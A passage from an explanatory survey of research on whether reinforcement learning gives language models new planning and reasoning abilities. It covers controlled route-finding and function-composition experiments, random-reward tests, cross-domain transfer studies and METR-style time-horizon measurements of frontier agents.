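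A base model's successes are more informative than its failures, because solving a problem even once with sound reasoning shows that the solution was available before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues therefore have good evidence that much of the improvement in small and medium-sized models on standard mathematics tests was greater reliability, but not that reinforcement learning can never add an ability. The coding results of Wen and colleagues appear to be a case where it did.

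A high pass@k is also useful only to someone who can recognise the correct attempt. A program can check 256 Blocksworld plans and pick out one that works. Someone who asks for a business plan has no such program, so they would gain little from knowing that one of 256 drafts is good.

For long plans, the same training can appear to add a new ability if we test whole plans, but only to make an old one more reliable if we test single moves. In an earlier example, a plan required 20 correct choices between two moves. A base model that gets each choice right half the time has a pass@256 of about 0.02%. If training raises its accuracy on each choice to 95%, it completes the plan 36% of the time, and its pass@256 is practically 100%. Reinforcement learning could therefore make a model much better at planning without teaching it any new moves. Because the base model would almost never complete the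 full plan, it would need to practise on shorter plans first or get rewards for partial progress.

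## Controlled comparisons of reinforcement learning and imitation

Repeated sampling can show that a base model already solves a problem, but not how it learned to, because outsiders rarely know what its pre-training data contained. Some researchers therefore choose the relevant training data themselves. They teach a model certain skills, withhold others, and then compare imitation with reinforcement learning, starting both from that same model.

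### Routes on a map

Wang and colleagues treated planning as finding a route on a map, and trained a tiny one-layer transformer to do it. Their main map had 100 places joined at random by one-way roads. Each training example gave a start, a goal and a valid route. The model imitated ten random routes for each of about a fifth of the possible start-goal pairs, then had to find routes for pairs it had never seen.

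They proved what imitation learns here, assuming that the model's next step depends only on where it is and where it is going. Let N(g, c, n) be the number of times a training route towards goal g went from place c to place n. The model that fits the data best takes that step with probability

P(n | g, c) = N(g, c, n) / Σₘ N(g, c, m)

where the sum covers every possible next place m. If ten training routes to the station passed the market and seven of them went on to the bridge, the model will choose the bridge 70% of the time, whether or not that is the best way.

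If no training route towards g passed through c, all the counts are zero and the model's choice there has no effect on the training loss. Suppose one training route runs from A through B to C, and another from C through D to E. Joining them gives a route from A to E, but no example shows a traveller at A who is heading for E. The model can therefore fit the data perfectly and still choose any next step from A when the goal is E. Nothing in the training pushes the network to get such pairs of location and goal right, although a network that uses the same weights for many pairs might still guess well.

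The theorem for reinforcement learning concerns policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO. Like GRPO, policy gradient trains the model on its own attempts, but its simplest form weights each attempt by the reward alone. If the reward is 1 for a valid route and 0 for anything else, failed routes have no effect on training, and the model only learns to imitate its own correct attempts.

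Reinforcement learning still did better in the experiments because it kept producing new examples. Suppose the model is practising the trip from F to E and generates a route through A, B, C and D. The verifier accepts the route, so the model now has an example of which step to take from A when the destination is E. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose under policy gradient but fell steadily when the model kept imitating the original routes.

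Wang and colleagues repeated part of this on Blocksworld with four blocks, which has 73 possible arrangements. The model imitated 50,000 routes that together included every legal move at least once, but its weights barely represented some of the rarer moves. After policy gradient training, the weights represented many of these moves more clearly. The paper's abstract presents this as confirming the theory in practice, but the check measured only how well the model had learned which moves are legal. It didn't test planning for unseen goals, because the imitation data covered every pair of start and goal.

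### Why correct answers become less varied

Wang and colleagues also proved that under this form of policy gradient, the variety of the model's answers keeps shrinking on average, even after training accuracy reaches 100%. Researchers call this diversity collapse, and here it comes from chance. Suppose two routes are equally good and the model takes each half the time. In a batch of ten attempts it might take the first route six times, and the update then makes that route slightly more likely. The next batch may reverse the change, but nothing pulls the model back towards an even split, so the probabilities drift. Once one route has nearly all the probability, the model can't relearn the other because it hardly ever samples it. In the experiment, the model ended up with a single route for each pair, and its accuracy on unseen pairs began to fall.

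GRPO should stop this drift on any problem the model always solves, because all the advantages are then zero, but variety can shrink before that point.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, proved that training is more likely to reinforce correct solutions the base model already favours. Suppose the base model finds one correct solution in 10% of attempts and another in 0.1%. A group of 16 rollouts will include the first 81% of the time and the second only 1.6% of the time, so training usually reinforces only the first. This is the main reason the variety of solutions falls. Gai and colleagues add that favoured solutions also receive larger boosts, but these are proportional to the starting probabilities, so they don't change the ratio between two reinforced solutions.

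In one comparison, a GRPO-trained model scored 9.5 points higher than its base model with one attempt but 3.8 points lower with 8,192 attempts. The researchers then changed the reward to favour unlikely correct answers and to penalize unlikely wrong ones more heavily. The new model scored 12.7 points higher than the base model with one attempt and was still 1.6 points ahead with 8,192. Whether reinforcement learning causes diversity collapse therefore depends on how developers set the reward.

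The older remedy is the penalty for drifting from the original model. Wang and colleagues show that with this penalty, training settles where each step's probability is proportional to

(base model's probability) × exp(p/λ)

where p is the chance that the step leads to a valid route and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model takes the only good step 1% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the trained model takes it more than 99% of the time, but with λ at 0.5 it does so only 7% of the time. A strong penalty preserves variety, but it also preserves a weak model's mistakes.

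Q-learning, an algorithm that developers seldom use for language models, estimates the value of each possible next step. It kept the model's outputs varied and did better than policy gradient on unseen pairs, but it needed feedback on individual steps. When the reward depended only on the complete route, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

### Learning to combine skills

On the map, a model that practises can discover routes missing from its examples. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a full-sized language model can also discover how to combine skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, with meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". They first taught all 25 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by having it imitate worked answers that used one function at a time. Later prompts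 never explained what a function did.

In the second stage, some copies of the model trained on nested functions, such as reversing a string after removing its repeats. The tests used different functions from the training problems, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising particular pairs. One copy learned by imitation, attempting the problems and then training on its own correct answers.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
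|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Imitation of own correct answers, two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, two functions | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on nested functions also raised accuracy on chains of four from 1% to about 15%. On chains of five, a model trained on a mixture of single and nested functions beat the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with around 1,000 attempts. But in the studies by Yue and colleagues, the trained model's lead disappeared with more attempts.

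The types of error also changed. With the other kinds of training, more than half of the answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting altogether. After reinforcement learning on nested functions, none did. Instead, 55% of the answers failed only because the model got an individual function wrong, so most of the remaining failures were in execution rather than planning.

Wang and colleagues proved that the simplest policy gradient is imitation of the model's own correct answers, but the methods Yuan and colleagues compared differed in two ways. Their imitation generated a large batch of attempts before each round of training, while their reinforcement learning used fresh attempts for every update. Their reinforcement learning also made wrong answers less likely, which imitation doesn't do. Either difference could contribute to the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning,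 and the experiment doesn't separate them. It also doesn't test imitation of a better teacher.

The term "new skill" may also be too strong. Llama's original training data surely included a great deal of code with nested functions. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 examples that used only one function each, which could have biased it toward single functions. Reinforcement learning may have partly restored what Llama could do before that stage.

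The model could combine only basic skills it already had. Yuan and colleagues also tested Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 − 14 + 18 = 99. Reinforcement learning on nested string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, even though the model had done none on Countdown. The model had first learned basic Countdown skills by imitation, and without them it failed completely.

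*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same need for combined practice in tasks closer to ordinary programming. The models had to update data structures, the forms in which programs store information. A single-step task might be to insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3], and a combined task might be to insert, delete and insert again, then give the final list. Practice on single-step tasks improved performance on those tasks but did little for combined ones, while practice on combined tasks generally improved both.

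Each group had the same number of training steps, so the models trained on combined tasks practised more operations. That extra practice can't fully explain the gap, because the gap was largest on tasks where the models already did the single steps almost perfectly. In those tasks, the model had to carry out several branches of a calculation and merge the results. As the tasks grew, the performance of models that had practised only single steps soon fell to almost zero.

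He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound:

chance of failing the combined task ≤ C × (error rate on single steps)

C measures how poorly the single-step practice covers the situations that come up in combined tasks. Even with ideal coverage, C is at least the number of steps, so a 1% error rate guarantees only that a 20-step task will fail no more than 20% of the time. The guarantee weakens if combined tasks produce situations that were rare in the single-step practice, and disappears if they produce situations that never came up there.

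They also generated correct step-by-step solutions with a program and had a model imitate them. This model did well on tasks of the size it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones, where reinforcement learning held up better. Both combined practice and reinforcement learning raised accuracy only modestly on tasks that required unfamiliar skills, such as working in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a data structure.

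### When the model never succeeds

Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning doesn't always help a model that knows the basic skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if the model had first imitated some chains of two. If the model had imitated only single problems, reinforcement learning didn't improve it, although it could solve each part separately.

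*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), from November, reports a similar failure on chains of four string functions. Accuracy stayed below 3% with direct reinforcement learning. When the model first imitated combined examples, accuracy reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% with half as much training. Imitation can therefore teach a model to combine skills when suitable examples are available.

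These results may conflict less with those of Yuan and colleagues than they seem to. Their model started with two-function problems, which it could already solve given enough attempts. A model that starts with chains of four functions may never complete one, which leaves GRPO with no correct solution to reinforce.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, disagree more directly. In their experiments on writing programs, the ability to combine steps came entirely from imitation. Reinforcement learning maintained it but didn't extend it to longer combinations. A handful of examples that no shortcut could solve was enough to teach this ability, while ten times as many examples that a shortcut could solve had no effect. It is still unclear why Yuan and colleagues saw an extension to longer chains and Ma and Anand did not.

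In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran the most tightly controlled of these comparisons by pre-training their own small models, with 100 million weights each. They pre-trained the models on ten billion tokens of computer-generated word problems that required two to ten arithmetic operations. They counted an attempt as correct only if the final answer and every reasoning step were right.

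Reinforcement learning improved first attempts on problems of up to ten operations but did not raise pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were already familiar or much too hard did not produce these gains.

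In a second experiment, pre-training included long and short problems set in one context, such as a zoo, but only two-operation problems set in another, such as a school. When the second context made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, reinforcement learning did not extend the longer reasoning to it. At 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues call this exposure sparse, but 1% of ten billion tokens is 100 million tokens.

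They also divided a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using most of it for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best first-attempt accuracy on problems of that length. Using most of it for reinforcement learning worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

Most of these experiments point to the same conditions for learning something new. The model must already have the basic skills, its practice problems must require it to combine them, and it must occasionally solve those problems. If it can already solve nearly all of them within a reasonable number of attempts, reinforcement learning mostly makes it more reliable.

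### A placebo test

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues rewarded a model's answers at random to measure how much it would improve without correct feedback. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on information about which answers were right.

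Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

With random rewards, training should weaken any given habit as often as it strengthens it. One explanation for the gain is that GRPO's clipping makes the two unequal, which strengthens what the model already tends to do. For Qwen, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on this test. Another explanation is that random rewards might help Qwen recall answers it had already seen. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen correctly completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%.

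*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the memory explanation, partly because its experiments used training problems that don't appear in Qwen's listed sources. That rules out one kind of contamination, but the model could still have memorized the test problems. The paper also argues that clipping under random rewards works mainly by changing how varied the model's output is.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the effect of training depends on the starting model, even within one family. Two versions of OLMo-2 were trained on identical rollouts and random rewards, and one changed much more than the other. In another test, which replaced the questions with random tokens, the results depended heavily on whether the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem. The same was true of Qwen and Llama models. The instruction alone may be enough to bring out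 useful habits, which random updates can then strengthen.

A higher score from a Qwen mathematics model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from its verifier, unless the researchers also tested random rewards. Yuan and colleagues used Llama partly for this reason. The kind of gain that random rewards can produce is also unlikely to explain their main result, because reinforcement learning on single functions, with correct rewards, left accuracy on three-function problems near zero.

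Venhoff and colleagues (2025) steered a base model to reason without changing its weights. The abilities that steering brings out must largely be in the base model already. But steering still requires a way to choose when to apply it, and choosing the right step at the right time is a large part of planning. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to make those choices itself, it adds something useful even when the base model could already perform each step.

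### From artificial tasks to real ones

Artificial tasks make causes easier to trace because researchers know exactly which skills each problem requires. For real problems, such as planning a research project, it is usually hard to list the basic skills involved, and harder still to check that a model has them all. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Another limit is that most of the models in these experiments were small.

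Tests on more natural problems give mixed results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed two together. This fits the finding that practising skills separately isn't enough. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-weight model trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

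Even when a model can combine skills, some arrangements are harder than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the shapes of a model's Countdown solutions during training. The model learned expressions that split evenly, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)). A model that writes such an expression from left to right must choose the first number before it writes the part that determines whether that number is useful. This may be a mild form of the lookahead problem in the star graphs.

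The hardest cases require a method that isn't a combination of known ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate moving objects. The model combined features it had practised separately, such as a rotating box and a moving box, and passed all the checks on 60% to 70% of the new combinations, up from almost none before training. It succeeded partly because merging two pieces of code often requires no new idea. When a problem required a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as a perfectly repeating path, the model's success rate stayed near zero.

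## Transfer studies: training in one domain, testing in another

Developers train models on mathematics and code largely because a program can check the answers, but most people who want a plan need it for something other than mathematics. If reinforcement learning teaches planning in general, models should also improve somewhat on tasks they weren't trained on. Researchers look for this improvement by training a model in one domain and testing it in another.

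### Other tests in the same subject

The narrowest test of transfer is from one set of mathematics problems to another. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train several small models on one mathematics collection, then tested them on problems from American school contests. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 15.4% to 29.2% on the 2023 AMC and from 0% to 3.2% on the harder 2025 AIME. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 improved from 50.9% to 57.3% on the AMC but stayed at 14.8% on the AIME. Even within mathematics, a gain on easier problems may not extend to harder ones.

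Training on harder problems helps a model with harder problems, but it can weaken performance in other domains. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B either on a full range of mathematics problems or mainly on hard ones. The hard set raised the model's best AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 21.7%. On HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, the best score was 82.3% with the full range and 73.1% with the hard set. Scores on a harder programming test hardly changed.

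### Mathematics and code

The developers of Falcon-H1R, a model with 7 billion weights, compared training domains before choosing one. Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon-H1R*, started each run from the same model and reported the best scores they saw:

| Reinforcement learning on | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.6% | 64.6% | 60.4% |
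| Mathematics | 83.1% | 68.6% | 61.3% |
| Code | 79.2% | 70.8% | 59.7% |
| Science | 77.7% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics, then code | 82.1% | 69.6% | 62.2% |
| Mathematics and code mixed | 79.7% | 67.1% | 61.4% |

Training on mathematics improved the code score by 4.0 points, about two thirds of the gain from training on code, but training on code did not improve the mathematics score. The developers trained the final model on mathematics alone because adding a code stage lowered its average score on a wider set of tests.

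The differences are small, and one problem on the AIME is worth 3.3 points. The starting model had already been trained to imitate 3.1 million examples, most of them in mathematics, code and science. Training in mathematics may therefore have made existing programming skills more reliable without teaching any new ones.

Training models to trace a program's execution can improve their mathematics. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to predict a program's output by writing down the value of each variable after every block of code. The reward for these steps stopped at the first wrong value. Without any mathematics training, accuracy on mathematics tests rose by an average of 5.3 points. Tracking values through a program resembles working through a calculation, so these two tasks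 are probably more alike than writing programs and solving equations. The models also learned to imitate a larger model's solutions before reinforcement learning, so the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

### Familiar and unfamiliar domains

Cheng and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Their dataset, Guru, covers mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out a program's inputs or outputs) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time, then tested each model on all six domains.

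Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training came from another domain, but performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model had trained on them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three domains are common in pre-training text, so training on almost any reasoning task brings out skills the model already has, while the other three are rarer, so the model has to learn them. This explanation fits the finding that even random rewards can improve some Qwen models' performance in mathematics.

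However, Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how much of each domain the pre-training text contained, and difficulty could explain much of the pattern. Training in other domains raised scores on easy programming tests much more than on hard ones, although both are code. The base model had also scored lowest on the tests that improved least.

Scores on the zebra puzzles, in which clues about a row of houses determine who lives where, may exaggerate how specialized math-trained models are. After training on all of Guru, the 7B and 32B models scored 39.4% and 45.2%. Four models that other researchers had trained on mathematics, from the same base models, scored about 1% or less, though one of them scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, against 34.9% for the 32B Guru model. But the puzzle gives partial credit, so even a careless guess at every house should earn some points. Scores near zero suggest that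 many answers were unfinished or in a form that the grader couldn't read.

Training the Guru models in six domains didn't clearly help them in a seventh, instruction following. On IFEval, which tests this skill, the 7B model scored 35.8%, while three models with narrower training scored between 32.7% and 39.6%. It also ranked in the middle of the group on LiveBench, a mixed test. The 32B model led on LiveBench by more than five points but was practically tied for first on IFEval.

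### Training on games

Games seem a more natural way to teach planning than equations, because each move changes what the player can do next. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) built more than 360 game tasks drawn as grids of characters. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. They then tested all three on 3,100 computer-generated reasoning problems, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

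The original model solved 56.0%. Training on code raised this to 59.0%, mathematics to 62.3% and games to 63.5%. Games led mathematics by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0. That interval covers uncertainty from the test but not from training, because there was only one training run of each kind. With limits of about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, the mathematics-trained model scored highest. The comparison may also have favoured games, since they kept producing new situations while the mathematics problems stayed the same. It is safer to conclude that games worked about as well as mathematics.

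Much of the improvement may come from finishing answers within the token limit. The original model hit the limit in 22.6% of its answers, and the game-trained model in 6.5%. If just under half of the extra finished answers were correct, they would account for the whole gain. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that mathematics and code training also reduced unfinished answers, so finishing more answers can't by itself explain the differences between domains. But it could explain why all three kinds of training helped.

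Accuracy on contest mathematics stayed at about 78% after game training. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, accuracy fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, though the drop could be due to chance.

### Reading, instructions and conversation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested for transfer to tasks that need little reasoning. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. One copy imitated correct solutions by a larger Qwen model, and the other learned by GRPO from the answers alone. These were some of the results:

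| Test | Base | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Questions about planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Conversation about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
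| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while imitation raised scores in mathematics and on some reasoning tests but lowered the rest. Huan and colleagues found a similar split among more than 20 existing models, but the two groups in that survey had different starting points. Seven of the nine imitation-trained models they list had started from instruction-tuned models, which already had useful abilities that further training could weaken, while all the models trained by reinforcement learning had started from base models. Still, the split remained in another pair of models that shared a starting point.

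They argue that reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less. For example, they asked both models for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, then checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token. The ranking differed for 14 tokens in the reply from the model trained with reinforcement learning and for 158 in the imitation-trained model's reply, including many uses of "wait". The imitation-trained model had apparently learned to deliberate over a simple email as it would over a contest problem.

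This explanation is plausible, since reinforcement learning trains a model on its own writing. But the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 50 times higher for imitation. Although such rates are common for the two methods, the difference makes it unclear how much of the damage came from imitation itself and how much from larger updates.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce performance outside the training domain. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tracked a model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. After 100 steps, it had gained 1.7 points on mathematics and lost 0.3 points elsewhere. The gap then widened, and levelled off only after one full pass through the training data. The loss at 100 steps was small, but it contrasts with the gains that Huan and colleagues reported after 140 steps.

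All the tests in the table have answer keys or rules that a program can apply. IFEval, for example, can check whether the title of a resignation email has the right brackets, but not whether the email is tactful. The studies above didn't grade essays, advice or social judgement, so they can't show whether mathematics training makes a model better or worse at tasks like these, which have no checkable answer.

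Transfer studies also provide little evidence about calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Chaabane and colleagues describe Falcon-H1R's confidence as well calibrated, but their evidence comes from mathematics and science questions. Training could plausibly worsen calibration in other domains, since the usual reward gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

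### Scores below chance

Some of the largest changes in these studies are suspicious. ACPBench, as Huan and colleagues used it, is a multiple-choice test, and the base model's 10.7% is worse than guessing. On HaluEval, the model has to judge whether content is factual or invented, so guessing should score about 50%, but the imitation-trained model scored 2.3%. Forgetting alone wouldn't push the score that far below chance, so the model was probably giving answers that the grader couldn't parse.

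This affects the measure that Huan and colleagues use to summarize transfer. Their transferability index is

(average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain on mathematics) × 100

where a test's relative gain is the change in score divided by the base model's score. A test on which the base model did very badly can therefore dominate the average. ACPBench supplies about 87% of the reinforcement-learning model's relative gain on other reasoning tests, and CoQA about 88% of its gain on the tests that need little reasoning. Both could largely reflect learning to answer in the expected form.

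The gains in science and programming are harder to explain this way, because the base model already answered many of those questions correctly. These gains are the study's best evidence that training on mathematics helps in other subjects. However, a model that learns to write out more of its working may do better in many subjects without choosing its steps differently.

Researchers could separate these effects by showing the base model a few solved examples in the answer format and giving it the same token limit. They could also train another copy with a reward that depends only on format.

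### What changes inside the model

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (April 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' activations. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 problems, again by imitation or by GRPO. The training text differed because only the imitation-trained models saw a larger model's solutions. The learning rates again differed by a factor of 50.

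To compare models, Shi and colleagues used sparse crosscoders, extra networks that describe the activations of several models with one shared list of features. The crosscoder assigns every feature a strength in each model. For a comparison with the base model, they calculated

strength in the trained model ÷ (strength in the base model + strength in the trained model)

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the trained model. Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training, but imitation produced many above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few. This agrees with the evidence from tokens that reinforcement learning made smaller changes than imitation did.

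They then looked for features that might cause transfer. From each of five tests of science, medicine or common sense, they selected the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. They kept the features that were more active in the trained model on all five tests, which left 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero made the trained Qwen3-4B fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions, depending on the test. Boosting them in its base model corrected 21% to 38%. The features also had an effect on two tests that were not used to choose them.

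Shi and colleagues conclude that a small set of features controls generalization across tasks, but their choice of questions makes this hard to judge. They used only questions that the base model had answered incorrectly and the trained model had answered correctly, so changing the models' answers could only raise the base model's score or lower the trained model's. On PIQA, which offers two options per question, random guessing would correct half of the base model's errors, while boosting the features corrected 28% for one model and 33% for the other. Shi and colleagues don't report the effect of changing randomly chosen features by the same amount, a check that Hanna and Ameisen made in their study of planning.

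The features may also control something simpler than reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1%, about the same as guessing, and reinforcement learning raised this to 50.5%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before reinforcement learning and 76.1% after it. The smaller model may have gained mainly by learning to treat the test as questions to answer. If so, some of the 50 features would help a model take a multiple-choice test and have little to do with planning.

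### Transfer of planning itself

Few of these tests involve planning. The closest in the study by Huan and colleagues is ACPBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about separate parts of planning problems and doesn't require a complete plan. Models trained by imitation scored slightly higher on it than models trained by reinforcement learning. Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite more direct evidence from lmgame-Bench, a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning on Sokoban or Tetris improved performance on other games and on planning problems. But a model might have improved at keeping track of a board without getting better at choosing moves.

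One way to tell better planning from better execution would be to train a model on mathematics and test it on two sets of disguised Blocksworld tasks with equally long solutions. In the first set, the model could achieve the parts of the goal in any order. In the second, the parts would interfere with each other. Better execution should help with both sets, but better planning should help more with the second.

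The researchers would also need several training runs and a model whose pre-training text they could search. If that text contained thousands of solved Blocksworld tasks, mathematics training might simply make the model better at using them. The largest models in the studies above had 32 billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems have. Cheng and colleagues found much the same pattern of transfer at 7 and 32 billion, but that is a narrow range from which to predict results for a model with a trillion.

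No program could check something like a wedding plan. Experienced organisers could instead compare plans the model wrote before and after training, without knowing which was which. They could then tell both versions of the model that the venue had cancelled and judge which one revised its plan better.

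## Observations of frontier systems on long and open-ended tasks

The strongest systems of late 2026 are far larger than the models in the transfer studies and can work for hours or days as agents that write code, run experiments and prove theorems. Outsiders can't retrain these systems with one ingredient left out, so the evidence is observational. But the systems have done several things critics once said language models couldn't.

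### A week of software work

The best-known measure of long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model is likely to complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, runs the model six times on each one, and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

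1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon completes half of eight-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks.

METR's time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This kind of work requires revising a plan, so the measure is relevant to planning.

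GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came from random slips at a constant rate, as in LeCun's formula, tasks of similar length would have had similar success rates. Most of the failures seem to come instead from particular things GPT-5 couldn't do.

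By May 2026 the best models had exceeded the range of METR's test, which METR warned was unreliable above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the test with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

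The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

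The same multiple of human time can represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

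### The same kind of agent on real research

METR designed its original tasks to have complete instructions and a result that a program can score. Real work is messier. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often its agents succeed at such work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks completed without human help:

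| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates vary widely with the type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

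If we fit METR's curve to the October figures, treating each band as a task near its middle, we get a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, both far shorter than a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability. An extrapolation from METR's results gives the strongest models of September a horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times Naam's central estimate for work inside OpenAI, which is therefore about 12 minutes. Naam concludes that influential forecasts badly overestimate what agents can do in practice.

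Naam is right that nobody should read METR's chart as a forecast of office work, and METR warns against this too. But the factor of 133 probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from other test scores. METR times people who are new to a project, and they take longer than the insiders whose effort OpenAI estimates. Some real tasks are also impossible or badly specified, so a person might not complete 80% of real tasks either.

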